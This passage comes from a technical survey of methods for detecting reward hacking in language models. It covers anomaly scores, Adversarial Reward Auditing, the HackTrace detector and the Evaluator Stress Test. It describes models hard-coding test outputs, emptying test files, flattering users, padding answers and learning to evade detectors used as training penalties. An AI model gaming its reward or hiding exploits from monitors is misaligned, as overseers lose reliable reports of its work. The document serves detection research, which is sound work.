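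Conversely, an exploit can look ordinary if it was already common before reinforcement learning, because the reference set then includes it. This shifts the average towards the exploit and, more importantly, increases the measured variation in the exploit's direction. If a share p of the reference responses contain the same exploit and otherwise look ordinary, the exploit can add at most (1 − p)/p to their squared distance, however extreme it is.

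With 128 numbers, the other directions contribute about 127 on average, so the exploit has to add about 41 to reach the cut-off of 168. At p = 5% it can add only 19, so a typical exploitative response would stay below the cut-off. It could exceed the cut-off only if the exploit made up less than about 2.4% of the reference set. Filtering outliers from the reference set would help only if the exploit is rare, because a common exploit no longer looks like an outlier.

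Exploits can easily be that common before training. Beigi and colleagues measured how often their starting model, before any reinforcement learning, showed the behaviours they wanted to detect. On a sycophancy test where users disagree with a correct answer, it gave in to the user 36.2% of the time. On programming problems with visible tests, it gamed the tests in 4.2% of its solutions. Both tests were designed to provoke the behaviour, so a general reference set would contain less of it. But a reference set for detecting test tampering would have to come from programming tasks much like these.

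### What a few audit labels add

A small number of expert reviews can address several of these problems. For example, an auditor can set the threshold using expert-reviewed responses from the trained policy instead of the chi-squared curve, which assumes that honest responses look the same before and after training. If experts have confirmed 200 randomly chosen responses as honest, a threshold that 10 of them exceed gives a false positive rate of about 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

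Experts then review flagged responses to estimate how many of the outliers are exploits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the method flags 600 of 10,000 responses, and experts review a random 100 of the 600 and find 60 exploits. The precision is about 60%, and the flagged group contains roughly 360 exploits. The other 40 reviews show what kind of honest work the method wrongly flags.

Neither check would find exploits that look normal because of the reference set. To find those, the experts have to review some of the 9,400 responses that the method passed. If they review 300 at random and find no exploits, the rate among passed responses is probably below 1%, because at 1% they would have only a 5% chance of finding none. That still leaves up to 94 missed exploits, so the method would have caught at least 360 of 454, or 79%, ignoring the uncertainty in the 360.

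These checks measure how well distance works but don't change the score. With enough labels, a developer could instead train a classifier to identify bad directions, so that (0, 2) and (0, −2) receive different scores. But it is hard to get enough examples of exploitation.

### Manufacturing the exploits

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), the method of Beigi and colleagues, has a language model produce the examples. The model, called the Hacker, learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. A small neural network called the Auditor reads the 4,096 activations just before the reward model's final score and estimates the probability A that the response is genuine. The two train against each other, with the Hacker maximising

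R + λ · log A

minus the usual KL penalty, where R is the proxy reward. With λ at 0.5, a response that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses only 0.05 points, while one it considers 10% likely loses 1.15. The Hacker therefore learns to find exploits that the Auditor does not yet recognise, and these become new training examples for the Auditor. A store of up to 1,000 earlier successes stops the Auditor from forgetting old exploits.

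The Auditor's genuine examples are responses that people preferred in the original preference data, and its exploitative examples are responses written by the Hacker. No expert reviews these labels, and some of the Hacker's responses may not be exploitative. The Hacker starts as an ordinary fine-tuned model, and even after training it may sometimes give a good answer, since good answers also earn high rewards.

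A revised version of the paper addresses this with two quantities. C is a response's alignment with the local preference direction, the direction in which preferred responses differ from rejected ones. G is its excess proxy reward. They combine into a score for how exploitative the response looks:

S = (1 − C) · G

A response gets a high S if it earns a lot of extra reward without resembling what people prefer. For example, a response with G = 2 has an S of 0.2 if C is 0.9, and 1.6 if C is 0.2. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, S distinguishes responses that are unusual in the preferred direction, which get a low S, from those that are unusual in other directions.

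The weakness is that C relies on people's recorded preferences being correct. Where annotators favoured long or flattering answers, the preference direction points partly towards padding or flattery, so a response that exploits this has a high C and a low S. Such responses can also enter the Auditor's training as examples of genuine quality.

Beigi and colleagues give no error rate for the exploit labels that remain after filtering. The closest figure is the Hacker's "verified exploit yield" of 0.71. Two other training objectives for the Hacker yielded 0.63 and 0.44. If the 0.71 applied to the Auditor's training examples, 29% of the responses labelled exploitative would not be verified exploits. A few hundred expert reviews would estimate this error directly, and would cost little compared with the three days of computing on eight GPUs that the method requires.

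### What the Auditor detected

Beigi and colleagues trained a separate Auditor on each of three kinds of exploitation and tested it on all three.

| Exploitation to detect | Auditor trained on sycophancy (AUROC) | Auditor trained on length bias (AUROC) | Auditor trained on code gaming (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Length bias | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Code gaming | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

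The Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and length bias, which occupy nearly the same region of the reward model's internal space, but they did only slightly better than chance between either of these and code gaming. An Auditor is therefore much less help with an unfamiliar kind of exploit, which is the case that anomaly scoring was supposed to cover. Exploitation spread more readily than detection did. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, so a developer who finds one kind of exploit has reason to look for others.

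Another test used 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with high proxy rewards. The reward model gave the two groups almost the same average score (0.91 and 0.89). GPT-4, reading only the text, rated the genuine responses 0.78 on average and the exploitative ones 0.34. The Auditor's averages were 0.82 and 0.19. The activations seem to contain evidence that is not obvious from the text, although the Auditor was trained extensively on these exploits and GPT-4 was not.

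The Auditor's average scores look better than an AUROC of about 0.8 would suggest. A detector that scored every response either 0 or 1, with the same averages, would have an AUROC of about 0.82. If the two tests used similar responses, the Auditor probably gave most responses scores close to 0 or 1, and nearly a fifth of responses got scores close to the wrong one. Some of those apparent mistakes could be errors in the labels. If 29% of the responses labelled exploitative were really honest, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.86.

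A more serious problem with the test, similar to the missing reasoning in MALT, is that an Auditor could do well by recognising the Hacker's style. The genuine responses came from an existing preference dataset, while the exploitative examples used to train the Auditor came from the Hacker, so different models probably wrote the two groups. Beigi and colleagues drew both groups' prompts from the same distribution, so the Auditor can't use the topic as a clue, but it could still use the style. A fairer test would include Hacker responses that experts had confirmed were honest, and would measure how often the Auditor flags them.

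### Using the detector in training

Both methods also use their scores in training. Miao and colleagues subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. When they trained Llama 2 this way, GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of a model trained with a standard reward model on 65.8% of prompts about harmful requests, and preferred the standard model's responses on 6.4%. ARA multiplies the reward by a power of the Auditor's probability, usually A². This cut the rate of code gaming from 61.3% to below 20%, compared with 39.8% for InfoRM's original bottleneck without the distance penalty. GPT-4 also assigned the gaming labels, but the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose slightly, which is independent evidence that the policy had not merely learned to hide its exploits.

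Using the score in training makes it less trustworthy for auditing afterwards. Pan and colleagues warned in 2022 that a policy trained against an anomaly detector would optimise against it, so the detector would have to withstand attempts to evade it. ARA prepares the Auditor for this by training it against the Hacker, but then freezes it while the final policy learns. Under the A² rule, a response that raises the Auditor's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 earns four times the reward, whether the response is more honest or its exploitation is only harder to detect. Likewise, a low MOP after training with the distance penalty is partly a direct result of the penalty. Auditing such a policy requires expert reviews, or at least a detector that was not used in its training.

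## Judge-made labels checked by a small human audit: HackTrace

Adversarial Reward Auditing labels a response as exploitative because the Hacker wrote it, and no expert checks the label. Another way to get many labels is to have a language model judge every output and a person check a sample of its verdicts. The judge's labels can then train a detector cheap enough to run on everything. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small detector that nearly matched a language-model judge (AUC 0.947 against 0.951) at roughly one ten-thousandth of the cost per transcript.

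In HackTrace, released in October 2026, Jiang and colleagues combined a judge, a human audit and a detector. They labelled 173,561 transcripts of a model working on programming problems, and a detector that combines several kinds of evidence reached an AUC of 0.997. But they trained and scored the detector on labels from the same judge, so copying the judge's consistent mistakes would not lower its AUC.

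### The transcripts and their prompts

The model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, worked on problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming competition tasks. It had up to three turns to write a program, see the results of some visible tests and revise its work. In one setting it could also rewrite the test file. In the other the tests were read-only, so the main shortcut left was to write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Twelve hidden tests per problem helped show whether a program really worked.

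Jiang and colleagues wanted many examples of cheating, so they told the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". In the read-only prompt, they also told it that printing the expected outputs counted as success, because an earlier prompt without this statement had produced no cheating in 160 tries.

About three-fifths of the shortcuts in the collection come from the read-only setting. They are awkward examples of exploitation because the model's instructions explicitly allowed them. The label records only that a program hard-codes its answers, not whether the model went against anyone's wishes, and a model that does go against them might have different internal activations.

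To test the prompts' effect, the researchers removed the permissive sentences and ran the model again. In the read-only setting, the share of transcripts with a shortcut fell from 22% to 0.9%. With editable tests, it did not fall (16.3% before, 19.5% after). The hard-coding was therefore mostly a response to the prompt, while the test tampering seems to have come from the opportunity to edit the file.

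### How a screening rule missed a quarter of the shortcuts

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For each transcript it received the problem, the original and final test files, an automatic comparison of the two, the final program and the test results. It then chose one of eight categories, including test tampering, hard-coded outputs and honest but wrong.

At first, the researchers sent the judge only transcripts whose solution had at least 20 characters and that either passed the visible tests or changed the test file. They labelled the rest honest. A random sample of 1,000 skipped transcripts from the editable setting contained 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file and written no solution, so the length rule had excluded them.

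The judge then read every transcript of that kind and every read-only transcript that the screen had skipped. This added 8,413 shortcuts that the original screen had missed, about a quarter of the 34,273 in the final labels. A detector trained on the original labels ranked the emptied test files well below honest failures, with an AUC of 0.16, because such files were labelled honest in its training data.

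In the final version, the judge labelled 136,900 transcripts. A rule labelled the other 36,661 honest because they failed the visible tests and left the test file alone. In the random sample, 5 of the 901 transcripts outside the emptied-file group contained a shortcut, so the rule probably mislabels about 200 transcripts, which is small beside 34,273. METR's searches for suspicious transcripts could not provide this sort of estimate.

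### A second model's opinion

Jiang and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label 107,035 transcripts from earlier batches, using the same procedure. The two models agreed on whether there was a shortcut in 95.9% of cases. Wherever they disagreed, one must have been wrong, so their error rates total at least 4.1%. The agreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on their error rates, because both models could be wrong about the same transcripts.

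Language models often do make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of chat responses. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a group of n is worth as

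n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.56, two judges are worth about 1.3. This is only a rough guide to HackTrace, which used different models on a different task.

Choosing the second judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between leading judges from different companies as between three versions of Gemini.

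### What 305 human verdicts can certify

A human annotator then reviewed 305 transcripts from the test portion without seeing the judge's labels. The researchers stratified the sample by choosing a set number of transcripts from each of the judge's categories.

| Setting | Label before the audit | Reviewed | Annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests | Test tampering | 60 | 56 |
| Editable tests | Other shortcuts | 25 | 22 |
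| Editable tests | Honest, by the judge | 60 | 60 |
| Editable tests | Honest, by the rule | 30 | 30 |
| Read-only tests | Shortcut | 80 | 80 |
| Read-only tests | Honest and correct | 25 | 25 |
| Read-only tests | Honest but wrong | 25 | 23 |

The annotator agreed with 296 of the 305 labels (97.0%), giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. These figures do not apply to the whole collection, because more than half of the sample had a shortcut label, compared with a fifth of the collection. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the audit checks the labels but does not measure their error rate.

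The audit is good evidence for the shortcut labels in the read-only setting. If 4% of them were wrong, a random sample of 80 would almost certainly include at least one mistake, and the annotator found none. The 30 confirmed labels from the rule are much weaker evidence, because even if 9% of the rule's labels were wrong, a sample that small would contain no errors about one time in seventeen. The earlier sample of 901 gives much stronger evidence about the rule.

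The audit is least informative about shortcuts the judge missed. In the read-only setting, the annotator found a shortcut in 2 of the 25 transcripts that the judge had called honest but wrong. The test portion has about 13,400 read-only transcripts that failed the visible tests and were not labelled as shortcuts. If 8% of those also contain one, the judge missed about 1,070 shortcuts. It found 5,466, so it would have caught about 84%. But 2 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 26%, so the judge could have caught as many as 98% or as few as 61%. Jiang and colleagues describe the two cases as borderline, so the estimate also depends on how strictly an auditor defines a shortcut.

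Most of the other disagreements were also about the definition. In five of them, the judge counted a change to the test file as a shortcut and the annotator did not. Some of these changes had only made the file invalid. If the judge was wrong in these five cases, its errors all go in the same direction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that agreement measures can be high even when a judge has a systematic bias.

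A larger audit could make better use of the same budget by focusing on the uncertain groups. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends that a judge rate every output and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of output where the judge's ratings predict human ratings poorly. For HackTrace, that would mean reviewing fewer read-only shortcuts and more honest failures, and weighting each group by its true size.

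Such a design can tolerate a bad judge as long as the human labels are right. In the simulations of *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), the estimates remained valid even when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82. Their validity depended on random selection for human review, and the judges' quality affected only how many human labels the researchers needed.

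### Why the annotator's assistant matters

The HackTrace annotator used a language model to help read and interpret the code. The annotator made every final decision, but people who see a model's suggestions tend to adopt them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to tag excerpts from community conversations. Without help, the workers' majority verdicts included 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's tags first, their majority verdicts included 81% to 87% of them.

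This made GPT-4 look much better than it was. Its F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted workers' labels and 0.79 against the assisted workers' labels. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a similar effect in expert annotators, whose agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they could see its suggestions.

The effect on HackTrace was probably smaller. The annotator did not see the judge's label, and whether a program prints memorised answers is less subjective than what a conversation is about. But if the assistant misreads a confusing program as the judge did, its explanation can lead the annotator to the same wrong verdict. The explanation can also affect where the annotator looks. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which model-written reviews drew expert developers towards minor faults without helping them find more of the serious ones.

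Shared mistakes also make the audit harder to correct. If an annotator is sometimes wrong, the audit measures the judge's agreement with the annotator instead of the judge's accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover the judge's true error rates when the annotator's error rates are known. The correction assumes that the judge and the annotator err independently on outputs with the same true label. An annotator who relies on a model similar to the judge may violate that assumption.

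A second, unassisted review would show how much this matters. The programs are short because the model could write at most 600 tokens per turn, so an experienced programmer could probably read most of the 305 without help.

### Attempted shortcuts and successful exploits

A cheating program can still fail its tests. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave each transcript two labels. It counts as an attempt if the final files show tampering, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of particular inputs or another way around the tests. It counts as a success only if it also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones:

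success = attempt × (passes visible tests and fails hidden tests)

If the model deletes one failing test but another test still fails, the transcript counts as an attempt but not a success. Most attempts in the editable setting are unsuccessful, and only 333 of the 2,478 attempts in the test portion succeeded.

The choice of label strongly affects what a detector learns. The table gives AUCs in the editable setting for detectors that read the model's activations.

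| Detector trained on | Ranking attempts above other transcripts | Ranking successes above other transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 0.962 to 0.998 | 0.721 to 0.819 |
| Successes | 0.133 to 0.650 | 0.882 to 0.987 |

With an AUC of 0.133, that detector did far worse than guessing, giving most attempted shortcuts a lower score than honest work on the same problem. Failed attempts were labelled as negative examples in its training data, along with honest programs, so it was not trained to score them highly.

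It may also have learned to recognise programs that look likely to pass. Jiang and colleagues trained two detectors only to predict whether a program would pass its visible tests, and these scored 0.35 and 0.13 at ranking attempts. Similar detectors trained on successes scored 0.44 and 0.18. Jiang and colleagues argue that passing is not the whole explanation, but the similar scores suggest that it is a large part.

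Nearly all successes in the main training data came from the read-only setting, so detectors trained on successes had seen little test tampering. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only editable tests and 294 positive examples for each label. Detectors trained on attempts still reached 0.94 and 0.99, so missing examples do not explain the result. The effect also appeared in a second model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but it was much smaller in the read-only setting, where most attempts succeed.

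This supports METR's decision to label attempts. A developer who wants to know which exploits earned a reward can train a detector on attempts and then keep only the flagged outputs that passed. A detector trained on successes may have learned to ignore failed attempts, so it can't be relied on to find them.

### Reading the activations

HackTrace reuses the activations the model computes while writing each token, so it does not have to run the model again. The hard part is turning the activations of several hundred tokens into one score, especially if only a few tokens reveal the shortcut.

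The simplest version averages the activations over all the tokens, or takes those of the last token. It does this for 22 layers, once for the full response and once for the code alone, which gives 88 summaries. A small linear classifier scores each summary, and the detector adds up the results. Averaging can hide a brief clue, so another version gives each token i its own score:

uᵢ = w · hᵢ + b

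Here hᵢ contains the token's activations from layers 18 and 24, rescaled to a standard size. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The detector then averages the eight highest token scores. A third version averages the scores in every run of 32 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

The combined detector adds these three scores to a fourth, weighting all four equally. The fourth score comes from static features of the final files. Some features describe changes to the tests, such as how many cases the model removed, and others describe the program, such as the share of expected outputs that appear in it word for word.

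The AUCs below compare transcripts within each problem, averaged over the 239 test problems that had both shortcut and non-shortcut transcripts. Comparing within problems changes some detectors' AUCs substantially. Qwen3-8B, prompted to act as a monitor, had an AUC of 0.92 when Jiang and colleagues compared transcripts across all problems, but 0.79 within problems.

| Detector | AUC, all problems | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests | Shortcuts caught at 1% false positives |
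|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% |
| Activations, eight strongest tokens | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% |
| Combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% |
| Self-report probe | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 91% |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 68% |

The self-report probe feeds the model its finished work, the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", then reads the model's activations. It takes about 31 milliseconds per transcript, compared with 8 for the combined detector.

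Static features do surprisingly well here, given that they need no access to the model. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post about a much smaller experiment, concludes that activations have little advantage over checking the output. The only exploit in that experiment was a bare copy of a number from the prompt. HackTrace's exploits are also fairly easy to spot, since 93% of the cheating programs in the read-only test data contain a comment naming the shortcut. But adding activations to the static features raises the share caught at a 1% false positive rate from 75% to 99%, which would matter to an auditor.

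The results are less certain for test tampering that works. Most tampering in the collection fails, so the high AUCs mainly reflect failed attempts. When only transcripts that passed the editable tests were compared, the eight-token detector's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.906. Only 17 problems had both honest and cheating passes, and the 95% interval for the lower AUC is 0.82 to 0.98.

The neutral prompts give a more realistic test of false alarms. Of the 4,000 read-only transcripts produced without permission to cheat, 37 contained a shortcut. With its threshold unchanged, the eight-token detector caught 27 of them and raised about 4 false alarms. This is encouraging, but the 37 came from only 10 problems, and the same model wrote both these transcripts and the training data. The result also doesn't show how well such a detector works on other datasets.

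### What the judge and the detector share

Some of the detector's accuracy may be circular. The same program that compared the original and final test files for the judge also produced the static features. If that comparison leads the judge to call a harmless change a shortcut, the detector can learn to make the same mistake, and its AUC will rise. The five test-file changes that the annotator considered acceptable may be examples of this mistake.

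An early version of the static detector learned which transcripts the researchers had sent to the judge. One of its features recorded whether a comparison was available for a transcript, and the researchers had produced comparisons only for the transcripts they sent. The detector reached an AUC of 0.883 even in the read-only setting, where the test file cannot change and the comparison should be useless. The researchers noticed the problem and removed the feature.

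The activations are better evidence because the judge was not given them. A detector that uses only activations has an AUC of 0.987, so the shared comparison cannot explain most of the result. But this detector is also trained on the judge's labels, so it can reproduce the judge's mistakes if the misjudged programs have something in common.

Small differences between detectors mean little under these conditions. When Jiang and colleagues randomly changed some of the rule-made labels, at about the error rate they found in their sample, the gaps between detectors moved by up to 0.006, which is more than the combined detector's 0.004 lead over the self-report probe. A more direct test would compare the detectors with the human verdicts, especially the nine that differ from the judge's. Nine cases are too few to rank detectors, but they could show whether a detector agrees with the judge when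 the judge is probably wrong.

### Using the detector as a training penalty

HackTrace is fast enough to score every response during training. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on read-only tests, with a reward of

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the programs that passed were cheating. With λ at 2 or 10, the share fell to between 1% and 5%. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts at a problem to 27–32%.

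GPT-5.4 again judged which passes were honest, so its mistakes affect these figures. The hidden tests provide a partly independent check. The share of attempts that the judge called honest and that also passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17%. The model therefore produced more working programs, but many of its "honest" passes were still wrong.

A small penalty may not reduce cheating at all. With λ at 0.5, cheating still accounted for 81% of passes when some visible tests were wrong and an honest program could not pass them. The detector correctly gave the cheating programs a high average score of 0.88, but cheating was still the best option because it received a reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for programs that failed.

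Training against a detector can also weaken it, as Pan and colleagues warned.

False alarms also do harm because they penalize honest work. In runs with λ at 10, a self-report probe trained on the original, incomplete labels subtracted an average of 1.99 points from honest programs that passed, more than the 1 point they earned. HackTrace subtracted 0.05. As training continued under the self-report penalty, the model submitted fewer and fewer programs, and by step 360 about 90% of its answers were empty. When the researchers retrained the same kind of probe on the completed labels, this collapse did not occur, and honest passes late in training averaged 26% of attempts instead of 6%.

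## Perturbing outputs and comparing checkpoints: the Evaluator Stress Test and rubric-based training

HackTrace's detector learned from a judge's verdicts, so it could reproduce the judge's mistakes. An auditor can also test the judge by altering an output and seeing how the score changes. If a high score mostly disappears when bullet points are turned into plain paragraphs, it probably came from the formatting. Unlike an anomaly score, this test needs no reference set of normal outputs.

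Auditors can also compare outputs from different checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. A polite closing line that looks harmless in one response is suspicious if it was rare at the start of training and later ends nearly every high-scoring response. The Evaluator Stress Test, which Akter and colleagues published in July 2026, relies mainly on altered outputs, while a study of rubric-based training released a month earlier compares checkpoints.

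### How the stress test works

For an output y with judge score J(y), the stress test creates two kinds of altered version:

- Format changes turn paragraphs into bullet points, remove headers or alter other markup. They keep the content, and keep the length within 5%.
- Content changes paraphrase the text or extract its key information, and keep the layout.

The test makes five versions of each kind, has the judge score them, and calculates how far the score falls on average:

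Δfmt = J(y) − average score of the reformatted versions

Δcnt = J(y) − average score of the reworded versions

It then combines the two into one statistic, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

G = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε)

G is meant to run from 0 to 1, with a high value indicating that the score depends mostly on format. Akter and colleagues used human-labelled outputs to set the threshold at 0.6. Each new output then needs ten extra calls to the judge and no human review. At their figure of 0.8 seconds per output, testing 75,000 responses one after another would take about 17 hours.

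The comparison is meaningful only if the alterations preserve the meaning. To pass the automatic checks, the two versions must have similar embeddings, and a language model trained to recognise implication must find that each version implies the other. About 94% of format changes and 92% of content changes passed, and people judged 87% of a sample to be equivalent. The false positive rate was 18.3% when format changes failed the checks and 6.2% when they passed.

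For content changes, though, the checks work against the purpose of the test. Δcnt is meant to measure how much the score depends on the quality of the content, but a faithful paraphrase keeps the content the same, so a good judge should give both versions nearly the same score. That puts Δcnt close to zero. If an honest summary loses 0.02 points when reformatted and nothing when paraphrased, its G is about 1 and the test flags it. Deleting a key fact or inserting an error would better test whether the judge rewards substance.

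### Two worked examples

The paper applies the test to the two summaries that its judge scored almost equally, at 8.1 and 8.2 out of 10. The clear, concise one lost 0.08 when reformatted and 0.15 when reworded:

G = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.15) ≈ 0.35

This is below 0.6, so the summary passes. The repetitive one with added bullet points lost 0.31 when reformatted but gained 0.12 when reworded, so its Δcnt is −0.12:

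G = 0.31 / (0.31 − 0.12) ≈ 1.63

The test correctly flags this summary, but its G of 1.63 lies outside the stated range of 0 to 1. Rewording might improve a repetitive text, so negative values of Δcnt are probably common among the outputs the test is meant to catch. These values make G erratic. With the same Δfmt of 0.31, a Δcnt of −0.30 gives a G of 31, and a Δcnt of −0.32 gives −31. The test would pass the output in the second case, even though rewording it helped slightly more. Replacing negative changes with zero would fix this and give the repetitive summary a G of 1, but the published formula doesn't include that step.

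Negative values also undermine the paper's theoretical guarantee. Under that guarantee, when G exceeds a threshold τ, the judge's score exceeds the output's true value by at least Δcnt × τ/(1 − τ), minus allowances for errors in the checks. For the repetitive summary and a threshold of 0.6, this minimum is −0.12 × 1.5 = −0.18 before the allowances, so the judge could underrate the summary without violating the guarantee. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the judge does not underrate the reformatted version.

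### What the experiments found

Akter and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on four tasks: summarising posts, following instructions, handling unsafe requests, and answering questions with citations. They used two training methods and two judges (GPT-4 and the larger Llama model), which makes 32 combinations. They sampled outputs at ten checkpoints in each combination. People annotated 1,200 instances, 300 per task, and found about 17% exploitative.

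On the summarising task, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the last. For the Llama judge, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58. Exploitation would explain these drops, but a narrower range of quality might also explain part of them, since a judge's small errors reduce the correlation more when the outputs are all about equally good.

The full detector combines the perturbation test, a tracker for drops in this correlation, and a check for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning.

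| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.534 |
| Formatting features | 0.565 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.651 |
| Disagreement among reward models | 0.687 |
| Full detector without perturbations | 0.694 |
| Judge prompted to resist gaming | 0.700 |
| Full detector | 0.734 |
| Full detector with that judge | 0.789 |

All of these detectors beat the F1 of about 0.29 that flagging every output would give at this prevalence. The perturbations account for 4 points of the full detector's score.

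Perturbations contribute much less when the exploit doesn't depend on format. The researchers assembled 450 outputs containing confident falsehoods, flattering agreement or invented citations. The perturbation test alone caught 12% to 18% of them, compared with 76% of format-dependent exploits. An invented citation is just as false in a paragraph as in a bullet point, so reformatting doesn't expose it. The correlation tracker reportedly caught 67% to 71%, but a correlation describes a group of outputs, and it is unclear how the tracker classified individual ones.

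Detection held up well when the researchers changed the setting. Detectors tuned on one task scored between 0.709 and 0.728 on the others, compared with 0.728 to 0.734 on their own. Switching judges lowered F1 from 0.734 to 0.713 or 0.718. With thresholds set on the smaller Llama model, F1 was 0.741 on a Mistral model and 0.727 on a Qwen model. With new alterations, such as reordering sentences or making the tone more casual, F1 was 0.709. But the perturbation test checked for much the same weakness throughout, a judge's preference for certain surface features, so these results provide little evidence about how well it would detect a new kind of exploit.

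The paper also reports early warnings, a median of three checkpoints before human raters preferred the trained model's outputs less than half the time. The warnings came from the correlation tracker, not the perturbations. The tracker compares the judge's scores with human scores, so someone has to keep rating outputs during training. Yet the published protocol makes human review optional after the first five checkpoints.

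The abstract also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 episodes of games and simulated control tasks, but this result does not test the perturbation idea either. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported identical figures for six detectors, none of which perturbs anything, and the 2026 paper describes the same six.

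### Figures that contradict each other

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. In the table of results by task and judge, the "overall" row has a precision of 0.742, a recall of 0.786 and an F1 of 0.763, exactly the same as the row for summarising with GPT-4 as judge. Every other row is lower, so these can't be the overall figures. The F1 scores in the eight rows average 0.737, close to the 0.734 that the paper gives elsewhere. An overall F1 of 0.734 is therefore more plausible, and the abstract's precision and recall are each about 3 points too high.

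The paper's signs are inconsistent, which makes it harder to tell what the test measured. The paper reports that format changes, such as adding headers, increased scores by 0.23 on average while content changes decreased them by 0.08, and it interprets this as exploitation. By the paper's definition, Δfmt would then be −0.23 and Δcnt +0.08, but its worked example of exploitation has the opposite signs. G can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because reversing both signs leaves the ratio unchanged at about 1.53.

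An output that loses points when its bullet points are removed may have exploited the judge's bias toward them. If adding bullet points would raise an output's score, the judge has that bias, but an auditor would be wrong to flag the output because it has not used them.

Other results are impossible as printed. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 increases recall from 75.2% to 78.6%, although a higher threshold can only remove flags. The F1 scores of 0.734 for the full detector and 0.534 for length alone reappear in another table as AUROCs, a different measure. The protocol allows no alarms before the sixth checkpoint, but the paper reports alarms at the third and fourth.

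These problems do not show that perturbation fails. The 20-point advantage over a length-only detector is too large for a 3-point reporting error to explain. But an error of that size could change the conclusions about the perturbations' own contribution, which is 4 points, and about the reported losses between tasks and judges, which are mostly 1 to 2 points. The contradictions also suggest that the tables did not all come from one consistent calculation. An auditor could reasonably borrow the idea and test it on fresh labels, but should not rely on the published error rates or the 0.6 threshold.

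### Planting a weakness in the judge

The stress test examines outputs one at a time, which makes it hard to establish when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied that question with a judge whose weakness they knew. They are a different group from the developers of GRIFT. In rubric-based training, a judge scores each response against a written list of criteria. The researchers added a bonus for one irrelevant feature:

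training reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean score comes from a judge that applies the rubric. The bonus is 1 if another judge finds the chosen feature in the response and 0 if it doesn't. Since the researchers record both parts, they can see how much of a rising reward comes from the bonus. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues called the clean score the "gold" reward. The revised version drops the term, which makes sense because the score still comes from a language model. When two of the authors scored responses from 24 training steps by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

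The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to follow instructions and answer health questions. For each task, they ran separate experiments with bonuses for particular words, a friendly tone, self-praise and a fixed format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were tone on the instruction task and format on the health task, perhaps because the model seldom produced those features there by chance.

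The exploiting models performed worse than models given ordinary training, without a bonus. On a separate test of following instructions, the ordinarily trained model scored 33.3% and the three exploiting models scored 23.7% to 27.3%. On health questions, ordinary training raised the score from 42.8% to 47.4%, while the exploiting models scored 36.1% to 44.4%. Two of them did slightly better on health questions than the starting model. They would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the starting model as the base policy, even though the developer lost most of the improvement that training could have produced.

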